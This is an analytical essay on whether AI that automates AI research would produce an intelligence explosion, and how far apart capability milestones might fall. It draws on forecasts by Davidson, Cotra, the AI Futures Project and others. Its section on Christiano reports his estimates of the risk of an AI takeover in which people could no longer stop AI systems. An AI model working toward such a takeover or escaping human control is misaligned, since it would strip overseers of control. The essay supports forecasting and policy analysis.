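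Epoch AI's trend line rises by 14 points a year, so an average step equals about eight weeks of progress. Two milestones less than eight weeks apart on the trend would often arrive in the same release. The largest step, from OpenAI's o1-mini to its o1, equaled about five months. A single release could therefore reach two milestones that are five months apart on the trend, but no release so far has made a step large enough to reach two that are a year or more apart.

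Three companies set these records, and several releases can build on one pretrained model, so the interval between records is not the same as the time between model generations. In 2025, Tom Davidson put the time between frontier models at one to two years.

### Does retraining from scratch slow the loop?

In *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought, Davidson concludes that retraining would slow the acceleration of AI progress but not prevent it. He examines the objection that progress might not accelerate at all if every better algorithm has to wait for a new training run.

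His central estimate is r = 1.2, which means that once AI has fully automated AI research, software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. To double the pace of the whole loop, a company must also halve its training time. It can do this by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the computing, in half the time. The pace then doubles after every six doublings of efficiency instead of five, which lowers r to about 1.17 and lengthens the time to the divergence by almost 20%.

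Retraining slows the fastest scenarios substantially but moderate ones only a little. If the pace of progress would otherwise double with every doubling of software, retraining means that it takes two software doublings instead, and r falls from 2 to 1.5. If the first doubling takes 12 months and milestones are three doublings apart, the fourth gap between milestones then lengthens from about 30 hours to more than a month.

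Davidson's spreadsheet model gives longer delays. It starts when AI has just automated AI research and measures the months until the formula reaches infinity.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | With retraining, first run 100 days | With retraining, first run 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

The two calculations differ because they make different assumptions about the period before full automation. The first assumes that companies shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up. The spreadsheet assumes that automation arrives while runs still take about three months, in which case retraining roughly triples the time. Acceleration would therefore be slower after a sudden start than after a gradual one, which would give a government caught by surprise somewhat more time to respond.

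But slower retraining can also make the jumps between models bigger. In the spreadsheet, algorithms double in efficiency about once a month. Over a 100-day run, that is roughly a tenfold improvement, which would not show up in a new model until the next run finished. If milestones were a factor of eight apart on the same scale, each new model would pass at least one and sometimes two.

Retraining slows the loop less if companies can shorten it or make large gains without it. Davidson assumes that they can finish training faster by splitting the work across enough chips, and concedes that the delay could be much longer if they can't. His calculations also set no minimum training time, which is why they can reach infinity, while Ord expects training time to stop falling at some point. Davidson also notes that better prompting, tools and fine-tuning improve a model without retraining it from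 scratch, and could allow a very fast takeoff if those gains were large enough. Ord's doubts about scaffolds count against this, but nobody has measured how far an AI system could take such improvements.

A lack of suitable training data could also slow each generation. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that AI beyond human level would have to produce better training data than any that exists, because human experts could no longer supply it. The paper predicts that this would slow the intelligence explosion but not stop it.

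### When the gaps shrink

Ord thinks a minimum generation time is particularly likely, and describes how an explosion would unfold if each generation multiplied capability by a constant factor. At first, human researchers drive exponential growth. As AI takes over more of the research, generations get shorter and growth becomes superexponential. Once generations reach their minimum length, growth is exponential again, but much faster. Finally, capability levels off near a ceiling.

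Suppose each generation doubles capability and milestones are three doublings apart. The first generation takes 12 months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, down to a minimum of three months.

| Phase | Gaps between milestones, in months |
|---|---|
| Human-speed exponential | 36, 36, … |
| Generations getting shorter | 29.3, 21.3, 15.6, 11.3 |
| Faster exponential | about 9, 9, … |
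| Approach to the ceiling | longer and longer, then no more milestones |

The gaps shrink only in the second phase, but they stay short throughout the third. The government from the earlier example needs 22 months to learn of a milestone and respond. That is slightly too slow for the second of the shrinking gaps, and 13 months too slow for every gap in the third phase, the faster exponential. If the jumps also grew, AI could start to pass several milestones per generation in the third phase, even though the generations could get no shorter.

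Gaps between milestones can also shrink when feedback is too weak to sustain an explosion. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a feedback loop in which progress gets harder at the frontier. In the model, even feedback that eventually died down brought forward both human-level AI and superintelligence. Making this feedback stronger shortened the time between the two, because superintelligence was further away and the feedback had longer to compound before it. This removed some of the warning time, even though the final ceiling did not change.

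## Whether AI that does AI research would produce accelerating growth

The stronger the feedback, the more it shortens the gaps between capability milestones. In the loop that matters most here, a company runs copies of its AI as researchers. They find better algorithms, which make the AI more capable or able to run on less compute, so the same chips supply more research labour. But good ideas get harder to find, because researchers use up the easy ones first. Progress accelerates only if research labour grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

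Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) to show how progress could slow or accelerate when AI does AI research. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the AI's efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months. The slowdown corresponds to a returns exponent of r = 0.42 and the acceleration to r = 1.42.

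Research labour could also jump at the start. Training a frontier model takes far more computing power than running a copy of it, and Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the chips used to train one could run hundreds of thousands of copies. They expect that by the time AI can do all of AI research, the copies will do the work of millions of top human researchers. But they add that the first such systems might need so much computing power for each task that ten million of them would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

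AI already does some of the work of AI research, though people still choose which problems to work on. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure overstates the gain in productivity. In a poll of 130 of its research staff, the median answer was a fourfold gain in output, which Anthropic also thinks is somewhat high. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

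### The equation behind the loop

The standard model starts from a 1995 equation by the economist Charles Jones, which Ord adapts to AI in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research work it does with a given amount of computing. L is the amount of research labour, and δ sets how productive that labour is. The exponent λ describes how well researchers work in parallel. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ = 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ = 0.5, because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. With the same amount of labour, each doubling of A divides the percentage growth rate of A by 2^β.

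Once AI does all the research, labour is the computing power devoted to it, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Putting L = CA into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C is fixed, δC^λ is a constant k, and dA/dt = kA^r with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth therefore accelerates only if λ is greater than β. With β = 0.7, for example, λ = 1 gives r = 1.3, and each doubling takes 81% as long as the last. With λ = 0.5, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes 15% longer. Buying more chips speeds up progress in both cases without changing r.

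In this model, AI gets more efficient but not more intelligent, so Ord calls the result a labour explosion. He considers the model something of a lower bound, because the AI systems doing the research could also work on making their successors smarter.

### What past research suggests about returns

Before AI does the research, one can estimate the returns from human work. Researchers measure how fast software became more efficient and compare this with how fast research effort grew. That gives the ratio λ/β, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Eth and Davidson call this ratio r, but it is not the returns exponent. To convert it, one also needs λ:

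returns exponent = 1 + λ(1 − 1/ratio)

A ratio above 1 always means an exponent above 1, so the two measures give the same answer on whether growth accelerates, but they can give very different answers on how fast. The table converts the estimates that Eth and Davidson report. The figures for individual fields come from work by Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI.

| Field | Ratio λ/β | Exponent if λ = 1 | Exponent if λ = 0.5 |
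|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) | 1.29 (0.75 to 1.58) | 1.14 (0.88 to 1.29) |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 1.38 | 1.19 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | 1.71 | 1.36 |
| Eth and Davidson's guess for AI software | 1 to 4 | 1 to 1.75 | 1 to 1.38 |
| The same with fixed hardware | 0.5 to 2 | 0 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 1.25 |

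Eth and Davidson give the image recognition estimate the most weight among the individual fields. Image recognition algorithms doubled in efficiency about every nine months between 2012 and 2022, and Epoch AI measured research effort by the number of researchers in the field. The estimate's range includes both a clear slowdown and an explosion. It would be wider if the average researcher became better or worse over the decade, or if headcount is a poor measure of effort. The data also cover the efficiency of training image recognition systems, while the feedback loop depends on the efficiency of running AI researchers.

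Eth and Davidson raise the estimate for AI software as a whole because better training methods combine with better prompting and tools, and because new abilities matter as well as lower costs. They think each factor could double the ratio. These adjustments are judgements with little data behind them. Without them, the case for acceleration rests mainly on an image recognition estimate whose range includes a slowdown. The central exponent of 1.2 that Davidson later used to study retraining is near the middle of the range for accelerating growth.

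The last row of the table is lower because all this progress happened while computing power was growing quickly, so some of it that seems to be due to more researchers may be due to more chips.

### Whether labour can replace chips

An idea for a better algorithm has to be tested, which takes computing power. Suppose research effort combines labour with computing for experiments, the two start out equally important, and the number of chips for experiments stays fixed. The value of extra AI researchers then depends on how easily labour can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when one input cannot replace the other and infinite when the two are perfect substitutes.

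| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 5.5 times | 500 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0 | no change | no change |

At an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited labour can only double research effort, so growing the AI workforce soon stops helping. At an elasticity of 1, more labour always helps, but effort grows only with its square root. The returns exponent then falls to 1 + λ/2 − β. If λ is 1, this lowers the image recognition estimate from 1.29 to 0.79, so the feedback loop slows down instead of exploding.

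But better algorithms could also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If doubling software efficiency halves the number of chips needed for the same experiment, a fixed stock of chips can run twice as many experiments. Labour and experiments then grow together, and the exponent returns to 1.29 whatever the elasticity. Eth and Davidson make this argument with the example of training a system the size of GPT-3 on a laptop. They also note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from experiments that used less than a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power.

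The argument works only if small experiments remain informative. If researchers have to test their ideas on models near the frontier, and those models keep growing, efficiency gains do not free up chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The two versions of their model gave different results. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive, partly because it is unclear whether larger training runs require larger experiments. They suggest that companies randomly vary how much labour and computing power their research teams get. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

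Training could become a bottleneck even if experiments do not. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence from Gundlach and co-authors that algorithmic progress has been about 2.5-fold a year for large models and 1.5-fold for small ones. Some improvements may therefore help only in larger training runs. In an extreme version, capability equals T × A, where T is training computing power and A is the quality of the algorithms, but it stops rising once A reaches T. If T is fixed at 10, better algorithms can raise capability to 100, and further discoveries have no effect until the company has more chips.

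AI could also help to supply those chips. Forethought estimates a chance of about 50% that better software alone could sustain accelerating progress, compared with 65% for AI that improves chip technology and 80% for AI that expands chip production. The feedback loops involving chips are slower because they require factories. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines such loops with an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, fully automating software research and 5% of other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. A chip shortage might therefore stretch an explosion from months to years, which would matter greatly to a government that needs 22 months.

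### How strong the loop is now

The estimates above describe a world in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough today, when AI does only part of it. Their condition multiplies three quantities, and growth in capability sustains its own acceleration if the product exceeds 1:

(return to research) × (gain in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of algorithmic progress) > 1

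The return to research is again the ratio λ/β. They estimate it at 1, because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year while research staff and experiment chips have also roughly tripled. They estimate from Epoch AI's data that making algorithms e (about 2.7) times as efficient adds 6.5 points to a model's ECI score. The condition then holds if each extra point raises research effort by about 15%.

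No one has directly measured how much a doubling of algorithmic efficiency raises research effort, but a rough estimate is possible. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI did not clearly speed up engineers. If AI now makes engineers four times as productive, each point raises productivity by about 9%. At that rate, a doubling of algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by only 48%, while the next doubling takes twice the effort. If λ is 1, each doubling therefore takes 35% longer than the last, and the returns exponent is 0.56.

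Changing one input reverses the answer. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate by Anson Ho that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when every kind of improvement is counted. That would raise the return to research to 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, so a gain of 9% per point would be enough. But the 9% figure assumes a fourfold productivity gain, which is probably too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, or only 2% to 4% per point. In a METR note on the paper (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham describe the calibration as very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

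The gain per point is also likely to rise. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. So even if the feedback loop has been too weak on average since early 2025 to produce accelerating growth, it could be strong enough for the next model.

### How much labour a doubling of progress requires

METR has found that capabilities at Anthropic improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that by the end of that year the faster pace was mostly due to AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) asks how much AI must be speeding up researchers to produce that result.

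Capability depends on software and training chips. If chip growth stayed at its old rate, software had to provide all the extra progress. To double the total rate of progress, software must improve three times as fast if it and chips used to contribute equally (3 + 1 = 4, instead of 1 + 1 = 2), or 2.5 times as fast if software used to contribute twice as much as chips. Cotra widens this to between two and three times because the size of the speedup and AI's part in it are uncertain.

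Software progress depends on both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally and that the elasticity of substitution is 1, so progress rises with the square root of labour. Making progress two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times the labour.

This estimate depends heavily on the weight given to labour. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour's weight is one third instead of one half, the same speedup takes eight to 27 times the labour. If labour and experiments were much harder to substitute for each other, with an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of labour could make software progress three times as fast. So if Cotra is right that AI labour caused the speedup, chips are not yet a severe bottleneck, unless AI has also greatly reduced the compute that experiments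 need.

Faster progress also uses up easy ideas faster, so the same labour achieves less each month. Cotra therefore raises her estimate to perhaps ten times the labour, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report about a 12-fold gain. She compares this to a researcher who does ten days of work in one, which is worth far more than ten researchers who must coordinate.

According to the growth rates in Cunningham and colleagues' paper, staff and experiment chips used to triple each year, which was enough to keep software progress steady. At twice that pace of progress, research effort must grow ninefold each year. If staff and chips still only triple, AI has to make researchers another nine times as productive every year to maintain the new pace. The required productivity gain would then rise from fourfold to tenfold in five months, in line with Cotra's estimate. At three times the old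 pace, it would rise from ninefold to about 56-fold in the same period.

Progress can therefore double in speed even if the feedback loop cannot sustain itself. If AI stopped getting more useful to researchers, progress would slow down again. Cotra is concerned that AI will keep getting more useful. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

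### Naam's objections

The technology writer Ramez Naam expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology has, but he does not expect an intelligence explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the feedback loop from AI doing AI research would have to be roughly five to ten times as strong to sustain itself.

He accepts that AI is already superhuman at some narrow tasks, but argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest. Anthropic's own evidence partly supports him. Its agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, and closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, compared with 23% for two human researchers. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Anthropic replies that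 most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude does this well. The loop also doesn't require AI to be good at everything. Cunningham and colleagues show that algorithms could improve at an accelerating rate while abilities useful in the wider economy lagged behind. Such a lag would weaken the case for imminent transformative AI more than the case for a fast loop.

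Naam also argues that impressive figures about AI's output hide sharply diminishing returns. This is plausible for code. In one of METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa calculates that merging eight times as much code implies that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive, which is a large gain but far less than eightfold. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples, starting with the low-hanging ones. A burst of easy improvements can look like the start of explosive growth and then stop. The burst continues only if each new model can make enough improvements that the last one could not.

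Naam objects that ideas get harder to find, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be necessary just to avoid slowing down. Those who expect an explosion agree that ideas get harder to find, which β represents in their equation. Even in Eth and Davidson's toy example of an explosion, each doubling takes 50% more papers than the last. The two sides disagree about whether AI can supply the extra labour quickly enough. Naam's objection is stronger for money, chips and electricity, which better algorithms do not directly provide. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

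Naam wrote in September that he saw no signs of acceleration. METR's finding on Anthropic, published in November, is direct evidence against that. Even without it, the absence of visible acceleration would have been weak evidence against a self-sustaining loop. Mikhail Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* defines a reproduction number for AI research, like an epidemic's. It compares how much an improvement in AI boosts later research with how much harder that research has become. When the number is above 1, small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next. If it is 1.1 and a cycle takes six months, the effect of an improvement needs at least 3.6 years to double, so a self-sustaining loop could look like ordinary progress for a long time. Nor does acceleration prove that a loop is self-sustaining, because a company can double its speed by spending more while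 its reproduction number stays below 1.

Naam links to Cunningham and colleagues' model, but his estimate that the loop is five to ten times too weak is more pessimistic than their calculation. Their figures of 9% and 15% imply that it is too weak by a factor of less than two. On their other assumptions, the loop would be five to ten times too weak only if AI made researchers about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive. That range is close to the lower end of METR's survey, but far below what Anthropic's staff report. Measurements of a single company could also understate the loop. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7, and each also passes on improvements worth 0.4 to the other. Neither could sustain the loop alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1.

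Naam also cites OpenAI's data as evidence of a weak loop, though one of the company's figures supports either side. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has become much more valuable for research. But it also means that research inputs have grown faster than they assumed, so each unit of input may be producing less progress.

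Naam says he could well be wrong and that the companies need to publish better data. He makes a fairly strong case against the claim that the loop was already sustaining itself in mid-2026. His case applies less to 2027, because the loop gets stronger as AI takes over more of the research.

### What this means for gaps

With λ at 1, Eth and Davidson's ranges allow returns exponents from 0 to 1.75. For some of these exponents, the table below shows the gaps, in months, between milestones that are three doublings of software efficiency apart. Following their rough figures, efficiency doubles every six months before AI automates AI research. The jump in labour then shortens the first doubling to one month.

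| Returns exponent r | Last gap before automation | First gap after | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | 18 | 4.2 | 10.1 | 24.7 |
| 1 | 18 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.2 | 18 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 1.67 | 18 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.13 |

Even in the top row, where progress slows down from the start, the first gap after automation is only about four months, because the extra labour arrives at once and diminishing returns take time to cancel it out. A government that needs 22 months to learn of a milestone and respond would be too late for the first two milestones after automation, whether or not there is an explosion. Whether it ever catches up depends on the exponent. The third gap is nearly 25 months if r is 0.57 and four days if r is 1.67.

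The 18-month gap is the same in every row because milestones move closer together only if AI passes them after the loop becomes strong. At r = 1.2, a government that waited until AI research was automated would have 4.4 months before the second milestone after that. If it reacted to the milestone before automation, it would have 22.4 months, which is just enough.

But AI speeds up research well before it automates all of it. If software is already improving two to three times as fast as it used to, as Cotra's calculation implies, the last gap before full automation is six to nine months instead of 18. The government that reacted to the earlier milestone would then have only 10 to 13 months.

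## How far apart published forecasts place the milestones

The gaps just calculated assume that milestones are three doublings apart. Forecasters have to choose real milestones, judge how much progress separates them, and estimate how quickly that progress will happen as AI does more of the AI research. The gaps they forecast range from a few months to more than a decade.

### Davidson's compute gap

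Takeoff in Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) runs from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. Davidson measures the distance between the two in effective compute, which is the computing it would take to train each system with the algorithms of 2020. On this scale a better algorithm counts as extra computing. Then

time = compute gap / growth rate of effective compute

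In his worked example, the weaker system takes 10^30 operations to train and the stronger one 10^36. Spending on training grows at 30% a year, compute per dollar at 40% and algorithmic efficiency at 40%. These are continuous rates, so they add up to 110%, which triples effective compute every year. At that rate, closing the million-fold gap in training compute takes about 13 years.

Davidson's best guess was that the two milestones are a factor of 10,000 apart in effective compute, which would take 8.4 years to cover if effective compute tripled each year. He expected faster growth, because companies would spend more as AI became more valuable and because AI would do some of the research. He guessed that AI able to do 20% of the tasks in AI research would speed it up by a factor of 1.3, and AI able to do 40% by a factor of 1.8. In his simulations, AI's help with research shortened the time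 between the milestones by a factor of about 2.5. He thought effective compute would probably grow more than fivefold a year between the milestones, and might grow 100-fold. A factor of 10,000 takes 5.7 years at fivefold growth and two years at 100-fold.

His median gap was three years, with a 25% chance of less than one year and a 20% chance of more than ten. He expected superintelligence less than a year after the gap ended. When he measured from AI that could do 20% of AI research to AI that could do all of it, the chance of a gap under three years fell from 50% to 30%. He argued that AI research is easier to automate than the economy as a whole, so AI would already do much of it by the time it could do 20% of the tasks in the economy. A government would therefore get noticeably more warning by watching AI companies than by watching the labour market.

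### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

In the scenario *AI 2027*, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, the whole takeoff takes less than a year. Its numbers come from a companion paper, Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), which assumes that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. A superhuman coder is an AI that does the work of a company's best coder, but faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. A superhuman AI researcher does the same for all of AI research. A superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better at AI research than any human, and a superintelligence is vastly better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

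For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long human researchers would take without AI and with a fixed stock of chips. They also estimated how many times faster research would go with the AI available at each milestone. The table gives their median estimates and the calendar gaps between their median dates.

| Step | Years for humans alone | Speed-up from AI | Calendar gap |
|---|---|---|---|
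| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 | 5 rising to 25 | 4 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 rising to 250 | 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 250 rising to 2,000 | 5 months |

A simulation raises the speed-up gradually between milestones and divides the time humans would need by it. If the speed-up grows from 5 to 25 by a steady percentage with each unit of work, it has the same effect as a constant speed-up of about 10, so four years of human work takes about five months. The published figure is a little lower, partly because Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher.

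Each step would take humans about five times as long as the one before, but the research speed-up grows just as quickly, so the calendar gaps hardly change. If research instead stayed five times as fast throughout, the 118 years of human work would take almost 24 years.

The speed-up of 5 from a superhuman coder is much smaller than the speed-up in coding itself, which Kokotajlo and Lifland put at around 100. This is because experiments still take time to run, and people still have to choose them and interpret the results. Four forecasts collected by the firm FutureSearch put the first gap at almost seven months instead of four months. The uncertainty is greatest for the last milestone, superintelligence, whose 80% interval runs from June 2027 to after 2100. It could arrive anywhere from three months to more than 73 years after the superhuman coder.

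### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced this chain with a simulation called the AI Futures Model. The forecasters first extrapolate METR's time horizon to estimate when AI will be able to replace a company's entire coding staff, a milestone they call the automated coder. The model then tracks research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) arrives when AI has the taste of the best human researcher and can take over AI research completely.

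The model now calculates the speed-up from AI. In each period, AI and human labour combine with chips for experiments to produce research effort. This effort improves software, though with diminishing returns, and better software makes the AI a better coder and researcher in the next period. The forecasters run this loop many times with different assumptions about the strength of each link.

The new model gave a slower takeoff. In the *AI 2027* calculation, each doubling of the research speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the last. In the new model's median case, improvements in taste alone would make each doubling take 1.2 times as long. This lowers the growth law's returns exponent, measured on the research speed-up, from about 1.5 to 0.74. Doublings got shorter in only 38% of simulations. But the new model also includes growth in the stock of chips, which keeps progress going even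 when the loop is too weak to sustain itself.

Under forecaster Eli Lifland's assumptions, the model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within a year and a 43% chance within three. Lifland's own estimates were higher, at 30% and 60%. The model leaves out AI that helps design and build chips, and companies with abundant AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, expected the automated coder in 2030 and the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2031.

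In these simulations, the milestones tend to be closer together when the first one comes early. Among simulations in which full coding automation came in 2027, 35% accelerated more strongly than the *AI 2027* calculation, compared with about 17% of all simulations. A strong feedback loop brings forward the first milestone and shortens the gaps to the later ones. So news that the first milestone is closer than expected should usually reduce the estimate of how much warning it will give. Kokotajlo was not sure about this, pointing out that if AI takes a long time to reach the first milestone, companies will have accumulated so many chips that the rest of the takeoff could be extremely fast.

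### The November 2026 update

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed surprised Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* estimates that AI is now progressing 1.7 times as fast as it used to. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4% and the chance of a SAR before 2029 at 50%. All the forecasters now think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that a Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028.

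TED-AI would also beat the best AI researchers, so it should not come before the SAR. If neither existed on 10 November 2026 and both exist by the end of 2027, less than 14 months will separate them. The forecasters' probabilities therefore imply at least a 35% to 65% chance of a gap that short. A government that needs 22 months to notice the SAR and respond would be too late in all those cases.

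Lifland and colleagues dated the SAR in several ways:

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much more productive AI makes them | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit to research from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
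| Keep only the AI Futures Model simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

They also used a toy model by Davidson. If better software alone can sustain an intelligence explosion, the model predicts superintelligence in about a year, passing the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) milestone sometime in 2027.

Most of the differences come from how each method treats further automation. The straight-line forecast for research taste assumes that AI keeps improving at its recent pace, which is faster than the historical one, without speeding up further. The exponential fitted to staff reports also leaves out the effect of automation on progress, and its starting point may be wrong because people may exaggerate how much AI helps them. The two dates for the ECI method reflect the same doubt about the reports. The December date assumes they are accurate, while the July date assumes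 that AI gave no meaningful help a year ago, so the whole speed-up has happened since.

The filtered model gives the earliest date because it lets automation raise the pace and because, in the typical surviving simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. When Lifland and colleagues also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later. A rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than the rise in most simulations that had only to reach 1.7 by November.

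Filtering is a reasonable way to use new evidence, but with Kokotajlo's assumptions, fewer than one simulation in 25 reached the required speed-up, so almost all were discarded. The remaining simulations have unusually strong feedback because that is how this model produces a large speed-up. If the real cause lies outside the model, filtering will still select for strong feedback, and the resulting forecast will place later milestones too early and too close together. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons their model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusions. The straight line is less vulnerable to this problem and still points to 2027.

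### Christiano and Cotra

Paul Christiano was the leading advocate of a gradual takeoff, in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. According to Davidson's report, Christiano's best guess in 2017 was that each doubling of output would take about half as long as the last, which is a hyperbola with r = 2. Davidson expected a bumpier path, with one or two doublings only a third or a quarter as long as the one before.

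Christiano gave three lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", meaning that AI systems would be in charge and people could no longer stop them. He put the chance at about even if development continued as fast as possible. He saw "meaningful risk in the next six to 12 months" but thought most of the risk lay later. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a podcast interview, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down, and the chance of a takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%.

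This is hard to reconcile with a slow takeoff as Christiano defined it in 2018. World output has been growing at about 3% a year, so it cannot complete a four-year doubling by the end of 2027. Superintelligence on that schedule could still pass his test, but only if its effects on the economy came years later, in which case the test would give no warning of the capability. Christiano still thinks superintelligence will more likely than not take longer than a year, so he has not entirely abandoned the gradual view. But he told Patel that companies' risk assessment and governance are probably too immature for them to notice when things start to go wrong and respond properly.

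Ajeya Cotra has moved in the same direction. In her 2020 report, which Davidson later built on, she put the median date of transformative AI at 2050. Her 2026 extrapolation to superintelligence within a year describes one possible future, not her median forecast.

### Forecasters who expect wider gaps

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). They disagreed mainly about whether better software alone can drive an explosion, with a fixed pool of chips and a roughly fixed supply of real-world data. Erdil gives such an explosion a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, because he thinks the evidence is too weak to justify a higher probability. Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%.

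Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. On his forecast, achievements like these would precede full automation by about 13 years. That is ample time to prepare, but it is unclear whether any government would treat such achievements as a reason to do so.

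Karthik Tadepalli's *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) focuses on the step from the SAR to TED-AI. He points out that METR measured progress in AI research at one company, which is evidence that AI may soon take over AI research, but not that such an AI could quickly become better than experts at medicine, law or management. People who expect a long gap usually argue that AI will first need data from those other fields, which may take years to collect however good the AI researchers are. Tadepalli finds this plausible but says he has not studied it enough to take a firm position.

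He also doubts the 1.7-fold speed-up. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments, and METR did not rule out that Anthropic did so. If computing for experiments grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast without any additional help from AI, according to a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Part of the apparent feedback loop could therefore be ordinary spending on chips.

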